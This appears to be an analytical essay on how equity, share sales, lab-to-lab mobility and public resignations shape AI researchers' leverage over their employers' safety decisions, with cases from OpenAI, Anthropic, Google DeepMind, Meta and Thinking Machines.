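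Forcing departing employees to stay silent also makes resignations less damaging to a lab's leaders. Losing a researcher delays the lab's work, but bad publicity could do more harm than the delay if the researcher explains why they left. If the researcher can't explain, the lab suffers only the delay. Its directors, remaining staff and regulators may also never hear about the problem that caused the resignation, so they can't object to it.

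It is hard to tell how many people OpenAI silenced in this way. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that the threat did not work on everyone, but people who signed could not say so, so signatures are much harder to find out about than refusals. OpenAI's quick retreat suggests that the practice was hard to defend once outsiders knew about it, perhaps because current employees could expect to receive the same papers when they left.

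### What happens when staff can sell

Cashing out equity has the opposite effect, because it makes leaving easier to afford. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, an average of about $11 million each. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request. About 75 people sold the full $30 million, and the rest averaged just over $8 million.

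Someone with $30 million in the bank, even before tax, can bear the loss of $12.5 million of unvested equity more easily than someone with a mortgage and no savings. The first person can afford to spend years at a university or a nonprofit, or not to work at all, and can hire a lawyer to read their exit papers. The sale therefore helps most with the most expensive kind of exit, leaving the industry.

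Most of OpenAI's staff did not gain this independence, because employees had to hold shares for at least two years before selling them. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 3,000 by August 2025, so most of the workforce had probably joined too recently to sell. Those who could sell were mainly veterans, many of whom would have signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Newer employees still had most of their wealth in shares they could not sell.

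OpenAI staff who sold shares kept a lot of equity. The company had authorised sales of more than $10 billion, according to a Reuters source cited by RTÉ, but staff sold less than two-thirds of that. Some had reached the $30 million individual limit, and others may have expected the price to keep rising. Someone who sells $8 million of shares and keeps $20 million is much freer to leave than before, but still has good reason to care about the price.

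A private company can also limit how financially independent its staff become, because it usually decides when they may sell their shares, how many and to whom, and it can set worse terms for people who leave. The documents Piper obtained gave OpenAI the power to stop former employees from selling their equity, which could have made vested units nearly useless to them for years without cancelling any. Former employees took part in the October 2025 sale, but as long as the shares were private, they still depended on OpenAI to approve the next one.

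Staff can also become too wealthy for their threats to be useful. A researcher with $30 million who wants to stop working will leave regardless of what the leaders decide, so the leaders have no reason to make concessions. Many people in this position keep working because they like the work or think it is important, and leaders may have the most reason to take their threats seriously.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

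Some Anthropic employees had already sold part of their shares privately before the company's stock market listing in November 2026, according to a June report, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The listing let far more people sell. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined equity of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, but the average is misleading. Lichtenberg reports that the seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each, worth about $139 billion in total at the offer price of $83. If the $232 billion includes them, the average for everyone else is closer to $17 million, and recent recruits will have much less.

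Staff can't sell all of this equity at once. Companies that go public normally ask existing shareholders to agree not to sell for a period, called a lock-up, so that a flood of shares doesn't push down the price. A lock-up usually lasts 180 days, but according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, Anthropic considered a longer one. It settled on releasing shares in stages over about a year.

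Employees could sell shares on the first day of trading, without waiting for the first stage. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that up to 315 million shares were free to sell that day. They belonged to current and former employees and consultants, and to officers and directors who were not founders. At the offer price, the shares were worth about $26 billion, nearly four times what OpenAI's staff had sold a year earlier. Nobody outside the company yet knows how many the holders sold.

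Further releases follow on fixed dates:

- up to 303 million shares on 15 December 2026 and another 303 million on 5 January 2027
- 353 million on 19 January and another 353 million on 2 February
- 1.7 billion shortly after the company publishes its results for 2026

These later figures cover investors and business partners as well as staff, so employees own only part of each batch.

A lock-up gives employees little reason to stay, and much less than vesting does, because someone who owns locked-up shares can resign and still sell them when the lock-up ends. Anthropic's first release included former employees on the same terms as current ones. A lock-up does keep employees' wealth tied to the company's share price for longer, and that price can change quickly. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed on Friday 20 November at $88.30, so an employee with 100,000 shares lost about $2.3 million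 on paper within days of the listing.

Some staff would still forfeit equity if they left after the listing. MarketWatch notes that the lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that holders will receive only later through stock options and restricted stock units. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, usually on condition that the employee stays until a given date. A public price may make leaving harder for these employees, because they can see every day how much they would forfeit, and those shares are almost as good as cash. But a rival can use the same price to calculate what it would have to pay to replace those shares.

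The biggest change is that once a company is listed, its employees no longer need it to organise share sales. After any lock-up ends, they can sell on the stock exchange, whether or not they still work at the company. Insider-trading rules still apply, and usually stop staff from selling in the weeks before financial results. A researcher who knows about a serious unpublished problem with a model may also have to wait to sell.

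AskFuzz's *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post-IPO* relays a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed requiring all employees to sell their shares through plans that fix the timing, amount and price of each sale in advance. Companies usually ask this only of top executives and some finance and legal staff. Anthropic had not announced a decision at the time of the report.

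Compulsory plans could make staff more independent in one way. An employee who can choose when to sell may put off raising a safety problem until after a sale, for fear of lowering the price. If the plan sells 2% of their shares every month, waiting gains them very little. The plans would also steadily turn equity into savings, even for people who would otherwise have held all their shares in the hope of a higher price. However, if Anthropic could choose or change the schedules, it would regain some of the influence over sales that it lost by listing.

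### What people with equity object to

According to *Amoral Drift*, equity turns staff against decisions that would lower the company's value. If so, it affects what they object to as well as whether they leave.

The researcher in the example has $20 million of equity, of which $7.5 million has vested. If delaying a model for safety reasons lowers the share price by 10%, the researcher loses $2 million on paper, while a colleague on a salary alone loses nothing. Even if the two agree completely about the danger, the researcher has a financial reason to oppose the delay that the colleague doesn't have.

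Unvested equity also makes it easier to leave cautious leaders than reckless ones. Suppose the rival still offers $10 million, and the leaders rush out a model and the share price rises by 20%. The researcher's unvested equity is then worth $15 million, so moving costs $5 million, twice as much as before. If the leaders instead delay the model and the price falls by 40%, the unvested equity is worth only $7.5 million, and the researcher gains $2.5 million by moving. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in November 2023, when Altman's dismissal put the value of their equity in doubt and it gave them much less reason to stay than it normally would have.

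A lab that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits, lose customers or provoke a government ban, and its shares will fall as a result. Employees who own those shares have a reason to prevent such accidents, perhaps a stronger one than employees paid only a salary have. But the share price reflects only the harm that investors expect the company to pay for, so it gives staff little reason to worry about damage that falls on other people or appears after they have sold their shares.

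Investors may also react more sharply to a delay they did not expect. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, a long pause may unpleasantly surprise investors, and staff who own shares would lose money along with them.

One employee's objection rarely changes what a company does, which is a serious difficulty for the claim. If an objection has a 1% chance of causing the delay that would cost the researcher $2 million, its expected cost to them is $20,000, a small sum for someone with $20 million. Most people who stay silent are probably more worried about their careers or their friendships at work.

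A collective threat is different because it might succeed. If the researcher thinks that joining a walkout would raise the chance of the delay from 1% to 20%, perhaps because the others are waiting for one more senior person, joining has an expected cost of about $380,000. Equity therefore discourages people most when their support would make the most difference. This may help explain why staff have found it easy to sign public statements about the risks of AI, because such statements seldom lower a company's share price.

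Giving equity away does not entirely remove an employee's reason to protect its value. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Particle.news reports that many OpenAI employees moved their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts whose owners get an immediate tax deduction and later recommend which charities should receive the money. Employees can't take the money in these funds back, so they no longer have a selfish reason to protect that part of their equity. But someone who plans to spend it on malaria nets or AI safety research may still want the share price to rise, and may be more willing to act on that wish because it is not selfish.

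There is little evidence that equity changes what individual employees object to. Kokotajlo spoke out with most of his family's wealth at stake, while only a few anonymous employees cited their equity as a reason to support Altman. Sums this large probably have some effect, but nobody has measured it, and people judge their own motives poorly when they stand to become rich.

A lab could pay retention bonuses in cash to keep its researchers without also giving them a reason to protect its valuation. OpenAI's August 2025 award let recipients choose between cash and stock. A researcher who took $4 million in cash over two years had the same reason to stay as one who took it in stock, but less reason to mind if a safety delay lowered the share price. However, employees who expect the price to rise may prefer the stock.

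## Does moving easily between companies strengthen the check or remove it?

Rival labs can buy out most of the equity a researcher gives up, so the most sought-after researchers change employers often. Luke Metz left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up he co-founded, for OpenAI in January 2026, and left OpenAI for Meta in August. According to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*, he gave no public reason for either move. Managers can't ignore researchers who can leave this easily, but they learn little from unexplained departures.

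### The case that mobility helps

A researcher with several job offers can object to a decision without much fear of losing their income, and their threat to quit is easy to believe. Leaders who know this have to keep staff reasonably content even when nobody is threatening to leave. A move to a rival also hurts a lab more than a move to a university, because a competitor gains the researcher.

Shengjia Zhao, one of the original developers of ChatGPT, apparently threatened to return to OpenAI in summer 2025, soon after joining Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that Zhao even signed the paperwork, and that Meta responded with the title of chief AI scientist. Meta says Zhao was a co-founder of the lab and had a leading role from the start. If the report is right, the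 threat won Zhao a better job within weeks, but no known change in how Meta develops AI.

Historical evidence from Sweden suggests that being able to leave can also embolden the people who stay. About a quarter of the population emigrated over six decades, mostly to the United States. Swedish employers could fire and blacklist union members, but workers had less to fear from this if they could move to America. On Hirschman's reasoning, emigration could instead have weakened protest at home by drawing away discontented people.

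Karadja and Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, tried to find out which effect was larger. Places that lost many people may have differed from other places in ways that also affected their politics, so the economists needed a cause of emigration unrelated to politics. They used frost, which ruined harvests in the 1860s and set off the first wave of emigration, especially from places near a port. Emigrants then sent prepaid tickets home to their relatives, so places with many early emigrants kept losing people for decades. Karadja and Prawitz compared the effect of frost near ports with its effect far from them across about 2,400 municipalities, controlling separately for frost and distance to a port.

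They found that emigration strengthened the labour movement. In *Can emigration lead to political change in poor countries*, a summary of the work, Karadja estimates that doubling emigration would move the average municipality to the 90th percentile for membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party. More people joined the 1909 general strike in high-emigration areas. These areas also spent more per head on welfare, even before democracy, when the rich had most of the votes, which suggests that local elites were making concessions.

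Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, disputes the result, objecting that the analysis ignores migration within Sweden, controls for too few other factors and measures emigration badly. Karadja and Prawitz (2020) had replied to an earlier version of this criticism in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom’s “Exit, Voice and Political Change”*, arguing that his point about measurement contradicted the results of his own test. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it is plausible that having a way out protects people who speak up.

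Swedish emigrants crossed an ocean, so Swedish employers as a group had fewer workers and more reason to treat those who stayed well. But when an AI researcher moves from Google to OpenAI, the AI industry has as many researchers as before.

### Why easy exit may leave nobody to complain

In ordinary workplaces, organised complaint has mattered most to people who could not easily leave. The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued that unions give workers a collective voice, which is "essential in the absence of meaningful opportunities for individual exit". They also explained that individuals seldom speak up themselves because complaining takes effort and annoys managers, while everyone benefits if it works, so each worker would rather somebody else did it. *Union Voice*, a critical review from 2003, notes theory and evidence consistent with their account. Labour economists who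 compared the same workers in union and non-union jobs found that workers quit less in union jobs, mostly because of the union and not because unions attract people who tend to stay.

A lab researcher with three job offers is in the opposite position. Quitting solves their own problem quickly, so they have little reason to spend months organising colleagues. But people who leave one at a time do much less to change a decision than the same people leaving together. In the first section's example of a lab with 100 employees, if 30 threaten to leave together, the leaders face a loss of 12, which is more than the 10 they would lose by conceding. If one of them leaves each month, the leaders lose 0.4 at a time and can hire a replacement before the next one goes.

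Freeman and Medoff also argued that when workers respond to problems mainly by quitting, employers learn what their most mobile workers want, which may not be what the typical worker wants. At an AI lab, the most mobile people are the leading researchers on large models. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists money, computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to pursue a technical approach among the things they care about. A lab competing for these researchers may work hard to keep them content and still have no reason to test its models more carefully.

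### How much turnover there is

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that uses its hiring data to help the companies it invests in. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that they show how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. Zeki Data, a British company, uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's figures for how many such people each lab hired for every one who left. The DeepMind figure is for the third quarter of 2026 and the others are for 2025.

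| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

If people left at a steady rate, SignalFire's 2025 figures imply that Anthropic lost about 11% of these recruits a year, OpenAI 18% and Meta 20%. Yearly turnover among engineers at 12 large technology companies is about 9% (SignalFire, 2026). The 2026 report has no retention figures for individual labs, and the 2025 figures mostly describe the period before Meta's big recruiting drive.

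Zeki's ratios of hires to departures partly measure growth. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and each lose 100 in a year. If one hires 200 people and the other 2,200, their ratios are 2 and 22, although their staff were equally likely to leave. Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind, and this difference must explain much of the gap between their ratios.

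The flows between particular companies show more about what researchers prefer. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. SignalFire warned that some of this imbalance was to be expected, since Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind had more staff who could leave. By Zeki's count, 60% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three direct competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

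High turnover also makes protest hard to see. If a lab with 1,000 researchers lost them at OpenAI's rate, about 180 would leave in a normal year, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 12. If an unpopular decision made ten more people quit, the total would rise to 190, and nobody could tell that year from an ordinary one. At a lab that normally loses 30 people a year, ten more would be an increase of a third, which would probably worry the directors.

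People who leave could remove the doubt by saying why, but researchers who move between companies in a small industry may later want their old jobs back, so they are unlikely to denounce the people who would have to rehire them. Metz went back to OpenAI, as did several other people who had left for Meta or Thinking Machines.

### Meta and Thinking Machines

In summer 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Apple for Superintelligence Labs, reportedly offering up to $300 million over four years. Some left almost at once. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight each returned to OpenAI within a month, without public explanation. Another researcher, Rishabh Agarwal, wrote that he felt "the pull to take on a different kind of risk". Business Insider counted at least eight departures from the superintelligence team, according to Gizmodo.

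Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, gave a much clearer reason for leaving in November 2025. Meta had asked him to report to Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of the new lab, and LeCun told the Financial Times, "You don't tell a researcher what to do." The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) adds that he raised $1 billion for a new company in Paris and drew its founding team almost entirely from Meta's research organisation. LeCun had objected publicly to how Meta ran its research, and Meta lost him and many of his colleagues, but Wang was still in charge the following August, when Metz arrived to work for him.

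Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines after leaving OpenAI, and in July 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly offered about $1 billion to buy it. When Murati refused, Meta began hiring Thinking Machines' founding team one by one. By April 2026, five members of the original team had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, reportedly received $1.5 billion over six years.

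Money seems to explain most of this. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff, who said OpenAI was offering "insane packages" to people who would return. The same person mentioned frustration with Thinking Machines' product plans, but said the company had since resolved it. Kahn and Goldman think a shortage of chips may also have contributed.

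The case of Barret Zoph, the start-up's technology chief, is less clear. Murati told staff that the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". OpenAI hired him the same day, and Fidji Simo, then a senior executive there, told colleagues that OpenAI did not share the concerns. Outsiders can't judge who was right. But if one lab will immediately hire someone another lab has dismissed for misconduct, mobility can shield people from accountability as well as protect critics.

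In July 2026 another co-founder, Lilian Weng, stepped down because the stress was damaging her health. The next day, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*, OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to work on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.

Thinking Machines appeared to recover quickly. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* reports that Murati named a new technology chief in the same announcement as Zoph's exit. The company released a large model in July 2026. None of the people who left is known to have asked for a change in how Murati ran the company.

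Kahn and Goldman's source also suspected that Simo hired prominent staff partly to damage the start-up's fundraising. That is a serious problem for mobility as a check, because a company can lose people simply for employing good ones. A small lab that was much more careful than its rivals would be just as exposed. Investors may respond by making it harder to leave. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) suggests that investors should demand tighter retention terms from founders.

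### Shazeer, Jumper and Google

In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known researchers within days. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind most large language models, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) calls both moves "genuine lab-to-lab defections", unlike departures that result from one company absorbing another.

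Shazeer had rejoined Google less than two years earlier, through a $2.7 billion deal with his start-up, Character.AI. In the statement quoted by Quartz (2026), he called the decision to leave difficult, praised his colleagues and did not complain about how Google was run. Jumper's reasons are less clear. DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other projects over the previous year, and 13 of the 29 have now left. Two of them, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper to Anthropic.

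Google treated the departures as ordinary, telling Fortune that people moved regularly between technology firms. A spokesperson was "grateful" for Jumper's contributions, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that current and former staff blamed aggressive recruiting, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock market listing. One engineer described large retention and equity bonuses for some staff, and another described long stretches of 60-hour weeks.

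Two months later Google did change who ran DeepMind. Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the technology chief, took over daily operations from California, reporting directly to Google's chief executive. Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* shows that the change began long before June, which makes a link to the departures doubtful. One Google executive said people there expected the change to speed up AI development. Three DeepMind engineers saw it as a loss of independence from Google, which Google denies.

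Even if the departures hastened the change, they pushed Google to race harder. Some of the staff were unhappy because their lab was behind, and the obvious way to satisfy them was to catch up. Google could do that and become a less cautious company.

Google also invests in some of the companies that its former employees start or join. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, left in August with several colleagues to found a start-up, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google will invest in it. Google is a large investor in Anthropic too. A lab loses less when its researchers leave for a company it partly owns.

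Replacements have so far kept arriving. DeepMind hires about two people for each one who leaves. Nolan, citing Zeki's figures, reports a "net loss" there in language models and related systems, because specialists in them made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners over the past year. But for every 100 people who leave, DeepMind loses about 19 of these specialists and gains about 31. Their number is probably still growing, even as their share of the staff falls. Few of the newcomers can match Shazeer, though, and a lab may need years to replace judgement like his.

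None of the moves described here is known to have reversed a decision about safety, a model release or the oversight of executives. This is only modest evidence against mobility as a check, because hardly any of the people who moved asked for such a change. Most movement between labs in 2025 and 2026 was about other things, so leaders had little reason to see it as criticism of their conduct.

### Who can't move easily

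Many employees have fewer choices than Metz or Shazeer. An engineer on an H-1B visa, a common American work permit for graduates, normally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another employer who will sponsor them. Moving to a rival lab is fairly easy, because rivals have lawyers who regularly handle visa transfers. Quitting in protest without another job arranged is much riskier, and so is joining a new company that may not survive. Like unvested equity, the visa rules make it easier to change labs than to leave the industry.

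Non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving, make it harder to move between companies. California does not enforce them against ordinary employees, but British courts may enforce reasonable ones. According to The Next Web's April report, DeepMind has been holding people to non-competes of six to twelve months on full salary. A year away from the frontier is a long time for a researcher whose knowledge dates quickly. The company still loses the researcher immediately, but its rivals have to wait until the non-compete ends to hire them.

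A paid non-compete has some advantages for exit as a check. It slows the transfer of skill to competitors, and a researcher may still be free to move to a university or charity immediately. Someone leaving in protest could live on the salary while deciding what to do next. But the clause also makes a threat to join a rival less believable, because the employee has to give up a year of work to carry it out. Long notice periods have a similar but smaller effect.

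Researchers who train the largest models can leave for any lab with enough chips. A university can't offer them enough, and Thinking Machines may have struggled to, even with $2 billion. In practice, these researchers choose among a handful of very large companies.

### When the rivals behave alike

Having several possible employers helps an objector little if they all do what the objector opposes. In the first section's example, staying was worth 12 to an employee if the leaders granted a demand and 8 if they refused, while another job was worth 10. This assumed that the other employer did not do what the employee objected to. If it does, the other job is also worth 4 less, or 6, so the employee stays even if the leaders refuse. The leaders can then refuse without losing the employee, however many labs are hiring.

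Competition for staff should restrain leaders most on matters where rivals differ. A lab that pays badly or rations its chips will quickly lose people to one that doesn't, but a lab that shortens its safety tests will lose people over it only if researchers can see that another lab tests for longer.

In April 2026, for example, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements, so a Google researcher who objected could not have avoided such an agreement by moving to any of them. Among the large American labs, the only real alternative was Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had responded by calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products.

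It is hard to know how many people choose Anthropic for this reason. It attracts more departing DeepMind researchers than any other company, but until November 2026 it could also offer them shares before a listing that was widely expected to be enormous. Axios, citing an unnamed source, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about recruits coming for the money and not the mission. Now that the company has listed, the quickest gains are gone. If researchers keep moving there at the same rate over the next year, that will be better evidence that they value how the company is run.

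### What the founding of Anthropic did to OpenAI

Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and had led much of the work on its early GPT models, left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with a group of former colleagues, including his sister Daniela. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to take people you trust and pursue your own. He denied that they had left because OpenAI made a deal with Microsoft or sold products, and said the disagreement was about how to do such things carefully and honestly.

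Anthropic's founders wanted more caution, but in the short run their leaving did not visibly restrain OpenAI. It took billions more from Microsoft and released ChatGPT in November 2022. The departures may even have led OpenAI to release it sooner. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to release their own. Anthropic did have one by then but had held it back, partly for fear of speeding up the race. It released the chatbot, Claude, in March 2023.

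OpenAI also lost critics who might have supported the directors in November 2023. But if they had stayed, they might just as easily have kept losing the same arguments for three more years, as Amodei seems to have expected.

Anthropic more plausibly influenced OpenAI later, by example. It published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its similar Preparedness Framework that December. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". But governments were also asking labs for such policies that autumn, so OpenAI might well have written one anyway. A published policy is also fairly easy to copy, since a company can usually revise its own version later.

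The founders' exit added a competitor and may have restrained OpenAI a little. It may have strengthened the check most by giving other employees another place to go. An OpenAI researcher who disliked the company's direction in 2020 could move to Google or a university, or help found a start-up. By 2025 the same researcher could do frontier work at Anthropic, which had a different controlling body and stricter public commitments, and engineers were moving from OpenAI to Anthropic eight times as often as the reverse. But they take their skills to another frontier company, so any public benefit depends on Anthropic remaining more careful than the labs they leave.

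Few groups could repeat what the founders did. They started when a small team could still train a leading model on what venture investors would risk. Murati left OpenAI with a comparable group of senior colleagues and raised far more at the start, but within a year she had lost most of those colleagues to competitors.

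## What changes when researchers resign over safety?

Most researchers who move between labs say nothing against the one they are leaving. Since 2024, a few have quit and publicly blamed the company's approach to safety. After resigning, they can no longer pressure leaders by threatening to leave, and leaders who give in afterwards rarely get them back. A public resignation therefore has to work in some other way.

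A researcher's resignation over safety can have three effects. The company loses the researcher's work. Outsiders may learn something, either from what the researcher tells them or from the fact that someone gave up such a job. The staff who remain lose a critic who knew the company's plans.

The first effect of a resignation is lost work, but one person's work is usually a small part of the company's total. In the first section's example, the leaders would lose 40 if 100 equally valuable employees walked out, but they lose only 0.4 when one leaves. The effect on safety depends on the person's job. The lab slows down slightly when someone who trains larger models leaves, which that person may have wanted, but if a safety researcher leaves, the next model can still come out on time with less safety work behind it.

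The information a resignation reveals can harm the company much more than the lost work, because it may reach customers, regulators, recruits and colleagues who are already thinking of leaving. In the same example, the leaders refuse if they see a 20% chance of the walkout and concede at 30%. If one public resignation raises their estimate from 20% to 30%, it changes their decision, even though the company loses only 0.4 in work from that departure.

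When a critic resigns, managers may never notice the loss, and their meetings probably become easier. The harm comes later, if they make a bad decision that the critic would have challenged, and even then they are unlikely to trace it to the resignation.

### The end of OpenAI's superalignment team

OpenAI created its superalignment team in 2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power, The Next Web reports. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had reached a "breaking point" with OpenAI's leadership, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He said his team had been "struggling for compute" for months and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

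When Leike spoke out, people who criticised OpenAI could still lose their vested equity under the company's exit papers. The amount he risked is not public. Sutskever's vested share had been worth about $4 billion six months earlier.

OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that the company was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. The closure alone is weak evidence, since any company might reorganise a team that had just lost both its leaders. Leike's complaint about computing power is better evidence, because it concerns the months before he left, when the team had to compete with products for chips.

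The departures did a lot of harm to OpenAI's safety work, though they affected little that its customers would notice. By August 2024 nearly half of its AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). A later team, Mission Alignment, lasted 16 months before OpenAI disbanded it and made its leader "chief futurist". Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so the field kept his work, but OpenAI lost one of the people best placed to demand the missing chips.

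### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team, and Zoë Hitzig was a research scientist at OpenAI. They resigned within a week of each other.

Sharma gave general reasons for leaving in the letter he published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, and did not name a decision that he wanted Anthropic to reverse. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that Anthropic's staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He also said he hoped to study poetry, and praised his colleagues' kindness and integrity.

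A footnote to the letter partly explains this vagueness. Sharma had described the pressures in two internal documents, one about transparency and accountability inside Anthropic. He wanted to share them, but his confidentiality agreements prevented it. His resignation brought him an audience, but he still wasn't permitted to tell it what he knew, and he then began a planned period of silence.

Anthropic probably lost more from Sharma's absence than from his resignation letter. He had helped build and deploy defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, which remained after he left. But he had also been working on ways for staff to hold the company to its values, which depends on someone continuing to push for it. He had been at Anthropic for about two years, so about half of his first equity grant would still have been unvested on a typical four-year schedule.

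Hitzig, who had joined OpenAI in 2024, left over something much more specific, its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) quotes her warning in a New York Times essay that the advertising could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand". This is a reasonable worry because people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves.

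Because Hitzig named a specific decision, outsiders could check whether OpenAI reversed it. There is no sign that her resignation led it to do so. In the first section's terms, *C* was large because dropping the advertising meant giving up a source of revenue. Losing one research scientist could not come close to outweighing that. What she gave up financially is not public.

### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff had,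 but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly.

The next day Coxon told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). His account fits Anthropic's six-month wait for the first shares, though some critics say he was there for only a few weeks.

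Coxon resigned at an unusually expensive time. If he had the $4 million, four-year grant from the earlier hypothetical example, the first $500,000 would have vested in early November, about two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing. Someone who mainly wanted money would have waited. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though it isn't evidence that he was right.

Coxon's sacrifice probably did not put his financial security at risk, because he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years. That equity also gave him an interest in a competitor of the company he was leaving. But he criticised both companies and suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which would probably have lowered the value of his OpenAI shares too.

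Coxon did not reveal any misconduct at Anthropic, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would force companies to "cut corners" or skip steps in their oversight. This is compatible with his claim that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, if joining the race is itself irresponsible. But outsiders had to judge a prediction about the industry, for which a researcher with four months at the company had only limited evidence.

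He disclosed that people at the labs said different things in public and in private. He wrote that executives "express fear privately" but choose their words for the press to sound sensible. Several of the people he was describing confirmed this, which makes his account harder to dismiss than one person's report of private conversations.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

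Hubinger and Marks said all this and kept their jobs, so employees could warn the public about extinction without resigning. Their case doesn't show that staff could criticize any company decision. Anthropic's leaders had long said that AI could be catastrophic, so colleagues who agreed with Coxon about the danger were not contradicting their employer. Publicly opposing the launch of a particular model would be a harder test of the company's tolerance for dissent.

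Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg (2026), who reports these figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, argues that the public was more ready to listen. Opinion had turned against data centres since February, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disliked the rapid pace of building them. Lichtenberg also points out that a claim can seem more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was more right than Sharma.

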